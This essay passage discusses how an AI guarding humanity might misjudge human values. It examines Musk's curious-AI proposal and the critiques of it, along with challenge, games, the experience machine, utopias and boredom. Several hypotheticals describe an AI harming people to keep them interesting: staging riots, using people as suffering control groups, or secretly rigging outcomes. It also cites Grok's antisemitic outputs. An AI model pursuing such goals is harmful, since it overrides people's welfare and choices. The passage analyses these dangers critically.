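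The reply is right about stories and news. A preserver that removed tragedies from libraries because they upset people would take away something many readers want on reflection. People may also want news about danger even though they find it unpleasant.

A taste for dramatic stories doesn't extend to the events in them. Someone who buys a war novel has chosen a few evenings of reading, with the safety and control that make it enjoyable. She may also pay higher rent to live on a quiet street. We can't infer from her buying the novel how much war she would accept in her own city, because she wasn't choosing whether to live through one. Yudkowsky makes the related point that the best story and the best life are judged by different criteria.

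Some people seek out real danger. Parachutists can feel anxious before they jump, then relieved and even euphoric. Their choice to jump is better evidence about how they want to live than any number of clicks, because they bear the consequences. But they chose and prepared for that risk, so their example supports letting people take risks, not exposing them or anyone else to dangers they did not choose.

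### An AI that keeps people because they are interesting

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed building a "maximally curious" AI that would try to understand the universe. He argued that it would protect humanity because humanity is interesting, and said that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since developers would then have to decide whose morality to use.

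The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He sympathises with Musk's reluctance to impose one group's morality but thinks the plan would be bad for people if it worked. An AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or it might be interested in both and make half of humanity suffer as a control group for the other half. Even if it began by studying happy people, it could learn what it wanted and move on. Alexander points out that scientists have occasionally raised colonies of contented rats, then returned to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

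The weakness in Musk's argument is that it makes only one comparison. Write I(x) for how interesting the AI finds a future x. Musk gives reasons to think that

I(humanity survives) > I(only rocks remain).

A maximally curious AI, however, would pick the future with the highest I among those it could bring about. The inequality doesn't settle whether that future contains human beings or, if it does, how they live.

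A simple calculation shows how interest could favour upheaval. Information theory measures the surprise in an event of probability p as −log₂ p, in units called bits. Suppose a city has a riot on one day in a thousand. News of a riot then carries about 10 bits, and news of a quiet day carries about 0.0014. The average surprise per day is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is about 0.011 bits for this city. H reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. An AI that wanted as much surprise as possible from the daily news would therefore start riots at random on half of all days. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the residents are better off.

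This is a crude model of curiosity. As Alexander notes, random noise is more complex than human beings by some formal definitions, so an AI that pursued complexity might replace people with noise. A better definition would reward the AI for learning and ignore unpredictability alone. But an AI that values learning eventually learns most of what it can from a given situation, and then has the same reason to move on as the scientists with their contented rats.

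Participants in online discussions of AI safety have also objected that curiosity is never neutral, because a curious mind needs some standard for which facts are worth knowing. If the AI took that standard from people, it would probably be more curious about conflict than about harmony, judging by the fiction people write. It might leave poverty and disease in place to see how people cope, or stop ageing for a few to watch a society with an immortal elite.

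This objection reasonably treats the conflict in fiction as a guide to human curiosity, since curiosity is a form of attention. It also shows why the Distancing-Embracing model matters for an AI that watches over humanity. Human readers enjoy disasters from a safe distance, and the AI would have that distance too. It would be in no danger from a famine and could end it at any time, while the people in the famine would have neither safety nor control. An AI with human tastes in stories could therefore treat real lives the way people treat novels.

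Whether an AI would inherit those tastes is uncertain. Current models mostly write calm stories, and Alexander suggests that an AI might be fascinated by something people barely notice, such as how fingerprints form. A curious AI might also have a reason to leave people alone. A biologist learns little about how wolves live in the wild by studying caged ones, and an AI would likewise learn little about how people normally behave by staging wars. This would protect people only as long as the AI cared more about undisturbed behaviour than about anything it could learn by experiment.

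Musk still defended the proposal in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, and that humans are "more interesting than rocks". When Patel objected that the AI could turn people into something more interesting still, Musk replied that destroying humanity would yield only a few more identical robots and lose the information humanity contains. He described all this in terms of probabilities, and called it the best goal he could think of. He also said he would tell Grok, his company's AI model, to expand human consciousness, which adds a concern for people that curiosity alone would not provide.

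In the same interview, he extended the idea to the whole universe. He suggested that if people live in a simulation, whoever runs it will stop it once it becomes boring, so the most interesting outcome is also the most likely. On this theory, a contented future would put everyone in danger. As with the curious AI, people would survive by entertaining an observer who doesn't share their lives.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that being kept alive to be as interesting as possible might not be pleasant. He also objects that Musk switches between the goals of understanding the universe and observing interesting things. An AI that only wanted to understand where humanity was going could make that question easy to answer by ending humanity. And if the problem with robots is that they are all alike, the AI could build different ones.

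Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a truth-loving AI to be lethal. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that happy, healthy and free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. They add that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if the evidence supported them. The episode is better evidence about how hard it is to control an AI's goals than about curiosity, because an instruction to be blunt differs from a desire to understand the universe.

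Musk's AI business is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, reported in October that the name would change again, with no date set. Since the interview, Musk's reported remarks have dealt less with why an AI would want to keep people. According to Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, he told staff in August that AI will inevitably grow beyond human control and that his company must therefore build it first.

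In October, *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that Musk had changed his emphasis again. He had long compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has little more to do. He had used the comparison as a warning about humanity's role in creating AI, but now suggested that humanity could count spreading superintelligence beyond Earth as a success, though he was still concerned about safety. By that measure, humanity could succeed even if it died out, whereas the curiosity argument at least gave the AI a reason to keep people alive.

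## Challenge as a human value distinct from drama

Few people who enjoy reading about a shipwreck would want to be in one, but many of them choose to take up chess, train for marathons or learn Mandarin. Some of the struggle in human writing therefore reflects challenges people want in their own lives. An AI would misjudge people if it assumed they want all the struggle they write about, or none of it.

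Challenge requires effort, a goal the person has accepted, and a real chance of failing. Buying a lottery ticket isn't a challenge, because it takes no effort. Carrying bricks across a yard takes effort, but anyone strong enough is certain to finish. A prisoner digging to a quota works hard and may fall short, but his guards imposed the quota and he hasn't accepted it as a goal.

Acceptance is the hardest part to define, since people also adopt goals under pressure. A refugee wants to reach the border, works hard to get there and may fail. To exclude her case, acceptance has to mean that a person who knows how hard the goal is would still pursue it even with a decent alternative. The refugee would have stayed at home if home had been safe.

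| Case | Effort | Goal accepted | Could fail | Conflict | Danger | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player at a club | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within the game | No | Little |
| Mountaineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Refugee | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Much |
| Parent of a newborn | Yes | Usually | Yes | Little | Little | Some |
| Soap-opera character | Little | Rarely | Yes | Constant | Often | Much, but fictional |

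The chess player faces a challenge with almost no drama. The mountaineer faces danger as well as a challenge, but she gladly uses ropes and weather forecasts to reduce the danger. She would still refuse a helicopter to the summit, even though it would be safer, because it would leave her nothing to climb. The parent would skip the sleepless nights if possible but accepts them as part of raising a child, so people can accept a goal without wanting every obstacle on the way to it. A parent who never chose to have the child may start out closer to the refugee's position.

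A soap-opera character has a lot of drama in her life but little challenge. She goes through affairs, kidnappings and amnesia, but seldom works at anything for long. A refugee's escape from war may take great courage, and people rightly admire it, but their admiration doesn't justify starting the war. She may later take on challenges of her own, such as qualifying as a doctor in her new country.

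Suffering often accompanies challenge without being part of it. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, discusses whether players of punishing video games such as *Dark Souls* have to suffer to find them rewarding. It suggests that such games may need a minimum level of difficulty to remain the games they are, although some players will suffer more than others at that level. If one player enjoys a fight that makes another miserable, the misery can't be what makes the fight a challenge.

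### Games and the value of difficulty

Games offer the clearest examples of challenge, because players make things difficult for themselves on purpose. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defends the carefree insect of Aesop's fable against the hard-working ant. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, he notes that choosing an inefficient method seems irrational in ordinary life but is essential in a game. His full definition has three elements:

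- The prelusory goal is a result that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
- The constitutive rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole by hand.
- The lusory attitude is the player's willingness to accept those rules because they make the game possible.

A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game. He would rather have the machine, so he lacks the lusory attitude. Challenge is broader than game-playing because it also includes goals whose obstacles nobody invented, such as those that parents and doctors accept.

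In *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka and Tasioulas offer rival explanations of why playing games is good. Thomas Hurka argues that difficulty is itself a source of value. Tying a shoelace is not normally an achievement, but it can be for someone with a disability, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale. He attributes both differences largely to how hard the thing is to do.

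He adds a simple model of what makes some achievements greater than others. Each goal a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. The total is

V = Σ (1 + mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of goals that served as means to goal i. Seven unrelated achievements are worth 7 units. Now suppose a person achieves one main goal by way of two lesser goals, and each of those by way of two smaller ones. That is also seven achievements, but the total is 7 + (2 × 3) + (4 × 1) = 17. A more complex plan has more places where it can go wrong and takes more skill to carry out, so the model gives more value to activities that are difficult in this way. If the main goal fails through bad luck, it drops out and the total falls to 10.

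Hurka offers the numbers only as an illustration. They measure how complex a plan is, not how hard a particular person finds it, so a beginner and a grandmaster who carried out the same plan would get the same score. They don't cover brute strength either, and he leaves open why people admire weightlifting more than pie-eating contests. A well-organised genocide would also score highly. For readers who find that unacceptable, he offers a weaker claim, that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral, so the difficulty of a war of conquest would add none.

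The lusory attitude is another source of value. Amateurs accept the rules partly because they make the game hard, and Hurka holds that loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good. A golfer who plays only for money faces the same difficulty but doesn't love it, and a farmer doesn't love the difficulty of his work either.

The value of an achievement also depends on its results. Hurka thinks people should admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov, even if their achievements were equally difficult, because Mandela freed a nation. If people could cure every disease by pressing a button, they could still go through a doctor's procedures as a game, but the game would lack the value of curing anyone. Hurka doesn't treat this loss as a reason to keep disease, and he allows that the world with the button could be better on balance.

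Other philosophers doubt that difficulty is the main attraction of games. Tasioulas replies that the main attraction is play, and *Games and the Good Life* objects to both accounts. C. Thi Nguyen emphasises the beauty players can find in their own actions, such as the elegance of a good move. Hurka notes that Nguyen also says striving in most games is desirable only when the difficulty is appropriate. These philosophers disagree about what makes a game worth playing, but they all describe people who chose to play.

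### Yudkowsky's argument about effort

Eliezer Yudkowsky extends the point from games to whole lives in his essay "High Challenge" (2008). He starts with the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. Those games will contain tasks that take effort, so someone could write a program to help players through them, but it would be simpler to make the games easier. If players wanted only points and gold, the games could be made easier until they were just a screen that displayed "YOU WIN" forever.

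Hardly anyone would want to play that game, so players must want something besides winning. Yudkowsky concludes that people should aim to replace low-quality work with high-quality work, not abolish effort. In a running race, for example, he thinks it matters that the other runners are real, that the runner relies on her own skill and will, and that nobody has fixed the result in advance.

He doesn't apply this to every goal. If someone had spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offered her one for thirty dollars, she should take it, because even one patient's suffering outweighs any enjoyment she might get from the search. Curing cancer is worth doing because it would lead to a world without cancer, whereas a race is worth running for its own sake, although the runner also has to care about the finish.

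One objection is that the right final state could give people everything they want from the race, as long as it included memories of running. But a surgeon could in principle implant the same memories in someone who never ran. If it matters whether a person actually ran, then the final state doesn't contain everything of value.

The "YOU WIN" screen suggests that removing all effort would ruin a game, but it doesn't show how much effort is best, and many players use guides and helper programs. Challenge is also only one part of a good life. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, an overview of the field Yudkowsky named, lists it alongside love, learning, pleasure and beauty, and warns against picking out one value to maximise. By that standard, an AI that made every life as difficult as possible would make the same mistake as one that made every life effortless.

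### Effort as a cost and as a source of value

People usually avoid effort when it brings them nothing else, which is some evidence that they don't value it for its own sake. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* cites experiments in which people preferred the less demanding option even when both options took the same time and carried the same risk of error. In another experiment, people accepted physical pain to avoid mental effort.

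*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) accepts that effort counts against an activity but argues that it also adds value. People climb mountains and run ultramarathons partly because these things are hard. Bownds (2018) explains in *The effort paradox*, a summary of the review, that effort can add value at different times. People may value furniture more after assembling it themselves (the IKEA effect), enjoy being absorbed in a task while they do it (flow), or prefer an effortful way of helping a good cause before they have begun.

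Experiments suggest that people can learn to seek effort. *The pleasure of effort* describes work in which participants did memory tasks of varying difficulty while researchers monitored their hearts and circulation for signs of exertion. The researchers based rewards on how hard participants worked, not on how well they did. Afterwards, people rewarded this way were more willing to take on demanding tasks. Older studies found something similar in rats and children, who worked harder after being rewarded for a difficult task than for an easy one.

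This supports the claim that effort can become attractive, but it also suggests that people came to like effort because it repeatedly led to rewards. Someone whose hard work had never been rewarded might not like it at all.

In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, participants could earn money by sorting numbers. About a quarter of them kept choosing the effortful option even when it brought no extra money. When asked why, participants said they found the task interesting, wanted to stay in practice or disliked waiting with nothing to do. Some may also have wanted to impress the experimenter, and the sorting may have been too easy to feel like much effort. Of these reasons, only finding the task interesting comes close to valuing difficulty.

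In the two experiments of *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants repeatedly chose between an easy task and a harder one, and strongly preferred the easy one. A minority sometimes chose the harder task, especially when they could earn more by doing so. They tended to be the people whom it slowed down least, so they may often have chosen it because it wasn't very difficult for them, rather than because they liked difficulty.

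Who benefits also seems to matter. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports that past effort made people value rewards for themselves more and rewards earned for someone else less. That fits poorly with the idea that people prefer effortful ways of helping, though working for a stranger in a laboratory is very different from running a marathon for a charity one has chosen.

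Later reviews have not resolved the paradox. In *Effort paradox redux*, Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders still describe effort as something people both avoid and pursue. In *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) point out that researchers can't yet explain why mental effort feels costly.

These experiments have a more basic limitation as evidence about challenge. Sorting numbers for a psychologist takes effort, but few participants would have chosen it as a goal of their own. The results suggest that people don't generally value effort for its own sake. They are weaker evidence about how people value effort toward a goal they chose, such as a pianist learning a sonata she has wanted to play since childhood.

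### The experience machine

A well-known thought experiment bears on whether such a pianist would be satisfied with the feeling of having played. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a device that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person might want. The pianist could feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank without knowing it. Other people could have machines too, so nobody would need her outside. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life.

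Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and concludes that they care about more than how their lives feel. He argues that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he argues that someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that human beings didn't make.

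These reasons are easy to confuse, and only the wish to do things bears directly on challenge. Nozick separates it from the others by imagining a "result machine", which produces in the real world whatever result its user would have produced. A novelist who used it would get a real book with real readers, but she wouldn't have written it. Nozick finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines.

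Philosophers long treated the experience machine as a decisive objection to hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes for them. Felipe De Brigard challenged this in 2010 by reversing the starting point, asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation and to choose between staying in it and leaving. He told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were really prisoners, and others that they were really millionaire artists.

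Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's original question and several new ones. In his preferred version, a stranger has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must now settle in one of them. He is used to both, so neither choice preserves his usual way of life. His life in the machine was much more enjoyable. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the question but made the two lives equally happy.

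| Choice presented | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Leave your present life for the machine, or stay | 84% |
| Already in the machine, with no details of real life | 54% |
| Already in the machine, and really in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Already in the machine, and really a millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | About 45% |
| Boris, equally happy in both | 90% |

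De Brigard attributes his results to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. People who think they are in reality want to stay there, and many who imagine they are in a machine want to stay there too. He repeats the objection in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) and adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk.

The bias probably explains some of the refusals, but its size is uncertain. De Brigard's groups were small, and leaving his simulation meant losing all one's friends, which is a good reason to hesitate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes only the 13% figure for the reversal, which makes the effect look larger than it was, because those participants were choosing between a pleasant simulation and prison.

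The answers about Boris suggest that people care about reality but will give it up for enough pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Rowland's participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Someone who cared very little about reality might therefore have used it to break the tie. But Rowland also asked for explanations, and of the 73 people who chose reality, only one wrote that it made no difference. Most said that reality mattered in itself.

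Arrieta Zefferino found similar results with a different method in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, which had people make choices on behalf of others whose beliefs might be false. Of the participants, 42% treated the other person's welfare as independent of beliefs, 29% cared about both beliefs and reality, and only 22% treated beliefs as all that mattered.

However, most of this evidence concerns reality, and people can be in contact with reality without doing anything difficult. One comparison in Weijers's work is more relevant to challenge. In an earlier version of the Boris question, he told participants that people inside the machine really did make their own decisions and strive for their goals. About 60% recommended the machine, against 54.5% in the later version, where the striving only felt real. With samples of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance. If people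 refused the machine mainly because it took away real striving, restoring it should have increased recommendations by more, although the promise of so much extra pleasure may have hidden the effect.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with two pills. Only 29% of their participants would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them better experiences while they went on living in the real world, and 89% would take one that improved their abilities. People were most willing to accept help that left them to do things for themselves. But they may simply have expected greater abilities to bring better results, so the study doesn't show that they valued the activity itself. A survey could separate these explanations by asking whether people would let the result machine write their novel, win their chess match or cure their illness. If they accepted the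 cure but refused the novel and the match, that would be good evidence that they value doing some things themselves.

### Whether only results and pleasure matter

A sceptic can explain most of these findings without assuming that people value challenge for its own sake. On this view, people put up with effort because it produces results or because success feels good, and they would skip the effort if they could have both without it. The laboratory evidence fits this view well, since people mostly avoid effort and learn to like it when it is rewarded.

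The view is right about many goals. Nobody wants a disease to be hard to cure, and a doctor who was disappointed by an easy treatment would have forgotten her patients' interests. Yudkowsky concedes the same point with his example of the alien's cure. The dispute is about activities such as chess, climbing and music, where the result matters little apart from how a person reaches it.

The deflationary view has trouble explaining the pleasure people take in these activities. Suppose a chess player is delighted to beat a strong opponent, then learns that he let her win. Her delight disappears, although the score hasn't changed. She was pleased because she thought she had done something difficult, which suggests that she already saw some value in doing it. How she came to enjoy chess doesn't settle the matter either. She may have learned to enjoy it because her parents praised her for winning,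 but she might still play decades later with nobody watching.

A deflationist can reply that the player only needs to believe she won fairly, so she would lose nothing from a deception she never discovered. Returning to the machine in 1989, Nozick asks whether we would want our own children to take pride in their art while the critics who praised it laughed behind their backs, without the children ever finding out. He thinks few people would call that a wonderful life, because people want their achievements to be real and take pleasure in them for that reason. A committed hedonist can reject this appeal to intuition. The answers that Rowland and Arrieta Zefferino collected suggest that most people share the intuition, but they don't show how strongly people hold it.

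In ordinary life, the two views usually recommend the same thing. A teacher who wants her pupils to enjoy mastering the violin has to let them practise, whether she values the mastery or only the enjoyment. The views differ when someone can supply the enjoyment without the mastery. A preserver might be able to arrange every chess match, without anyone noticing, so that each player won as often as made her happiest. The players would lose nothing on the deflationary view, but if challenge has value of its own, they would lose the challenge they came for.

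### Which difficulties people value

Many people seem to want some activities to be hard and to really succeed at them, but the evidence supports only this fairly narrow value. People don't generally want effort for its own sake, and they have good reason to remove difficulty that stands between them and something urgent, such as medicine. For difficulty to have this value, the person must have accepted it. It must also suit her abilities, since a beginner learns little from losing to a grandmaster in ten moves, and the grandmaster gains little from winning. Finally, the outcome must depend on what she does, and nobody can have fixed it for her. Whether a life of such challenges would eventually become boring, or would have too little at stake, is a separate dispute.

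Most of the drama in news and fiction does not meet these conditions. Passengers in a crashing aeroplane have not accepted a difficult goal, and nothing they can do will affect what happens. Victims of a murder or an epidemic are mostly in the same position. Wars are more mixed, because some soldiers volunteer and test themselves against a difficulty they have accepted, but conscripts and civilians caught in the fighting do not. Reports of races, expeditions and scientific discoveries do describe challenges. So do many novels, although novelists often add a betrayal or a death that the characters never accepted.

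Reporting bias also leaves out most challenges, because they are too ordinary for anyone to write about, such as a child learning to ride a bicycle, an apprentice making his first straight joint or a pensioner working through a hard crossword. A model trained on text would therefore learn from too much drama and too little challenge. Correcting for the drama by giving less weight to every kind of struggle would make the shortage of challenge worse.

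## The arguments against a utopia without trouble

People can play chess, learn the violin and climb mountains in a world without wars or epidemics, so the value of challenge gives a preserver no reason to arrange disasters. But some writers have argued that a future without serious trouble would be a poor one because it would repel or bore people, leave them without stories, or give their lives no shape. If any of these arguments succeeds, an AI with a taste for eventful futures would be at least partly right. But "trouble" can mean anything from a lost chess game to a famine, so it matters how much trouble each argument supports.

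Fun theory grew out of this dispute. According to LessWrong's overview of the field, the dispute matters in practice because people may lose the motivation to work towards a future worth living in if nobody can imagine one, and because opponents of longer lifespans often cite endless boredom. Fun theory is also a reply to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. A believer may say that people need hardship to be free, responsible and self-reliant. Fun theorists answer that anyone who designed a world for those purposes would have made a very different one.

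### Utopias that repel their readers

George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), complained in his *Tribune* essay "Can Socialists Be Happy?" that nobody had ever managed to describe permanent happiness. H. G. Wells imagined worlds without war, poverty, disease or overwork, but Orwell doubted that anyone wanted to live in them. He found the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels* who never quarrel, dreary, although Jonathan Swift meant readers to admire them. He also observed that preachers could terrify a congregation with Hell but had little to say about Heaven beyond gold, jewels and hymns.

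Dickens did better in *A Christmas Carol*, where the Cratchits sound happy at their Christmas dinner because for once they have enough to eat. Orwell suggests that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast. He explains medieval songs about spring the same way, since spring brought fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork in smoky huts.

Someone could turn these examples into an argument for trouble:

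1. Descriptions of a world without trouble repel readers.
2. What repels them is the absence of trouble.
3. Readers would not want to live in a world whose description repels them.

It would follow that a world people want to live in must contain trouble.

The first premise is plausible, although Orwell chose the books and judged them by his own taste. The second is doubtful, because the utopias he chose lack many other things. The Houyhnhnms choose their mates on eugenic principles and avoid strong affection, so a reader may miss love in their society more than quarrels. Orwell doesn't draw this conclusion. He says that everyone wants to abolish the evils that Wells abolished in his utopias. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache, which is a mistake about happiness but no reason to leave the toothache untreated.

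If Orwell's idea about contrast is right, and people can enjoy food only because they have gone without it, a world of permanent plenty would be joyless. But a small contrast may be enough. Someone who has walked all morning enjoys lunch without ever having starved, and children who eat well all year still look forward to Christmas.

William James tested the third premise by visiting a kind of utopia. In "What Makes a Life Significant", a lecture in *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899), he recalls a summer visit to the Chautauqua Assembly, a lakeside centre for adult education in New York State. It had a college, a chorus of seven hundred voices, every kind of sport and an endless supply of soda water, and no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James went for a day and liked it enough to stay a week. When he left, he was astonished to hear himself say "Ouf! what a relief!" He longed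 for something savage to restore the balance, even something as bad as the massacres of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire a few years earlier.

At first, James thought Chautauqua lacked danger and struggle. Then, from the train to Buffalo, he saw a workman high on the iron frame of a building and realised he had been looking at life "with the eyes of a remote spectator". He had wanted the heroism of novels and statues, and had overlooked the courage of the people who build bridges, dig mines and put out fires.

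James was happy while he was there and found the place intolerable only when he thought about it from outside, so his reaction is weak evidence that people would dislike living in such a place. Part of his complaint does concern living there, because he was a guest who had good company "and yet no effort", and he might well have grown restless by the second month. But a resident who ran the kindergarten or rehearsed the chorus would have had plenty to do, so James may have missed effort only because he had no work there.

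James goes on to argue that hardship alone doesn't make a life significant. He quotes Walter Wyckoff, who joined a gang of unskilled labourers and found their work a dull grind with no pride or sense of achievement. James concludes that a significant life combines an ideal, a goal that is new to the person who holds it, with the courage and endurance to pursue it. This is close to challenge in the sense used here, and James thought that people would have the chance of such a life under any outward conditions.

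In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky suggests another reason why fictional utopias are dull. Writers want to show how well their own politics would work, so they make their utopias comforting and safe. He argues that a better future would shock people from the present, just as the present would shock Benjamin Franklin, even if Franklin agreed that life had improved. Yudkowsky tried inventing a society by adding every arguably good change that offended him. Its people don't discuss science in public because that would spoil it for others, like revealing how a film ends. To his surprise, he liked this society better than anything he had seriously proposed.

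Yudkowsky warns against using shock as a guide, because most changes that would shock people are bad. Still, the exercise suggests that a utopia can be startling without being dangerous. He leans towards a "loud and scary Future", but only if nobody dies permanently.

### Whether an endless life would become boring

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that anyone who lived forever would become intolerably bored. He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept alive for more than three hundred years. Everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

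Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. A conditional desire assumes that a person will go on living. Someone may want painkillers for as long as she lives without wanting to live any longer. A categorical desire, such as the desire to raise a child or finish a book, gives her a reason to stay alive. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2016), reconstructs Williams's argument at length. In a simplified form, it has four premises:

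1. A person with no categorical desires will be permanently and intolerably bored.
2. A person in that state has no reason to live.
3. Each categorical desire runs out in a finite time.
4. The number of categorical desires a person can pursue is finite.

Someone who lived for ever would therefore run out of reasons to live.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, reject the fourth premise. They think that Williams and his allies picture a person's projects as a library with a fixed stock of books, which a patient reader must eventually finish. In fact, people would go on writing novels while she read. Suppose a person starts with N projects, exhausts r of them each year and gains g new ones. After t years she has

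N + (g − r)t

projects left. If N is 1,000, r is 2 and g is 1, she runs out after a thousand years. If g is at least as large as r, she never does.

Williams thought that a person's character limits which projects make sense to her. If so, someone who changed enough to enjoy anything new might no longer be herself in the way she cares about. But people already replace most of their projects between the ages of 15 and 70, and few think that the child they once were has ceased to exist.

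Fischer's *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) had challenged the third premise. Some pleasures exhaust themselves. A man who climbs a mountain only to prove that he can has no reason to climb it again. Others, such as music, good food and sex, can be repeated if enough time passes between occasions. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it. Lamont's pleasure presumably depended on thirst, which fits Orwell's idea about contrast, but thirst returns every day and ordinarily does no harm.

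The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that repetition eventually makes even the best activities boring. He thinks that after a million years of mathematics, an unsolved problem would still be new, but its novelty could no longer engage anyone. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that Kagan treats art and mathematics as sources of information, which a person can use up. They argue that people also value the experience itself, and that nobody gives up friendship because they have learned everything friends can teach.

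In *Life Is Good*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, Fischer borrows a test from Thomas Nagel. Every Monday, a healthy person chooses between another week of life and a painless death. Fischer says he would choose the week every time, which amounts to choosing to live forever. But he can't know what he would want on a Monday a million years from now, which is the case that worried Williams. Fischer adds that a life without projects could still contain enough pleasure to be better than death, just as a bored passenger on a long flight does the crossword and looks forward to the next meal without wishing for the plane to explode.

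Gorman takes a middle position, arguing that some people may have the right psychology to enjoy an endless life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That seems about as much as anyone can conclude, since the longest recorded human life lasted 122 years.

Even if Williams is right, his argument doesn't show that a utopia needs trouble, because Makropulos never lived in a utopia. She lived from the sixteenth century to the twentieth, through some of the worst wars in European history, and was bored anyway. His argument is about the length of a life, and it would apply just as well to a very long life full of disasters.

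In their reply to Williams, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin list the search for cures among the projects that will never run out, since new diseases will keep appearing. This could unintentionally support the case for trouble, but they mean it as a prediction. As with Yudkowsky's example of the alien's cancer cure, an interesting search for a cure is no reason to preserve the disease. People can also occupy themselves with physics, novels and friendship, which don't require anyone to be ill.

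### A mind without boredom

Yudkowsky ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the few things whose loss would remove most of the value of the future (*In Praise of Boredom*, 2009). He means both the unpleasant feeling and the preference for not doing the same thing over and over. People don't want to get bored with breathing or adopt new ultimate values every week, but they do want novelty at a level between the two. A chess player, for example, is content to use the same pieces and rules for decades but wouldn't want to replay the same game for the rest of her life.

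In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has learned almost everything about human values except the desire not to repeat the same experience over and over. It repeats the single best experience it can produce until the end of time. Nobody in this future suffers or complains, but Yudkowsky thinks nearly everything of value has been lost.

A sceptic might reply that intelligent agents have to explore in order to learn, so a capable AI would seek novelty anyway. The mathematics of exploration gives a reason to doubt this. In the standard problem, an agent chooses again and again among options whose average rewards are fixed but unknown. Over T choices, the best strategies pick inferior options only about

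c ln T

times, where c depends on the options. With c = 10, that is about 69 of the first thousand choices and 138 of the first million. The agent explores to find the best option, and almost stops once it is confident of having found it. An agent in a changing world has to keep exploring, but a powerful preserver could prevent the world from changing.

Most people want more from novelty than relief from boredom. A diner who has found her favourite dish doesn't plan to eat it every night, but only part of the reason is that she would tire of it. To preserve their happiness, an AI could make a town's residents relive the happiest day in its history for ever, wiping their memories each night so that they never felt bored. A hedonist who cares only about how life feels would have no objection, but anyone who thinks the residents have lost something must value variety for more than preventing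 boredom. Like the experience machine argument, this one rests on an intuition that not everyone shares.

An AI could therefore make a serious mistake by giving novelty too little weight. Developers might cause this if they tried to remove a taste for drama by rewarding a preference for calm, familiar scenes, especially as current models' stories already favour stability. They would need to distinguish novelty from danger. People can have new sciences, languages, kinds of music and friends without anyone being at risk, whereas life in a besieged city can be the same hunger and waiting every day.

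### A world without stories worth reading

Manuals on writing teach that a story needs conflict. Yudkowsky's essay *Serious Stories* (2009) quotes two blunter versions of the rule. The novelist Orson Scott Card wrote that "stories are about people's pain", and Jack Bickham, who taught writing, said that every scene must end in disaster. Yudkowsky had once assumed that if advanced AI turned out well there would be no more stories, because people could wish their problems away. He later wondered whether his failure to think of a good story about that future was a warning about living in it. He set out the argument in three steps:

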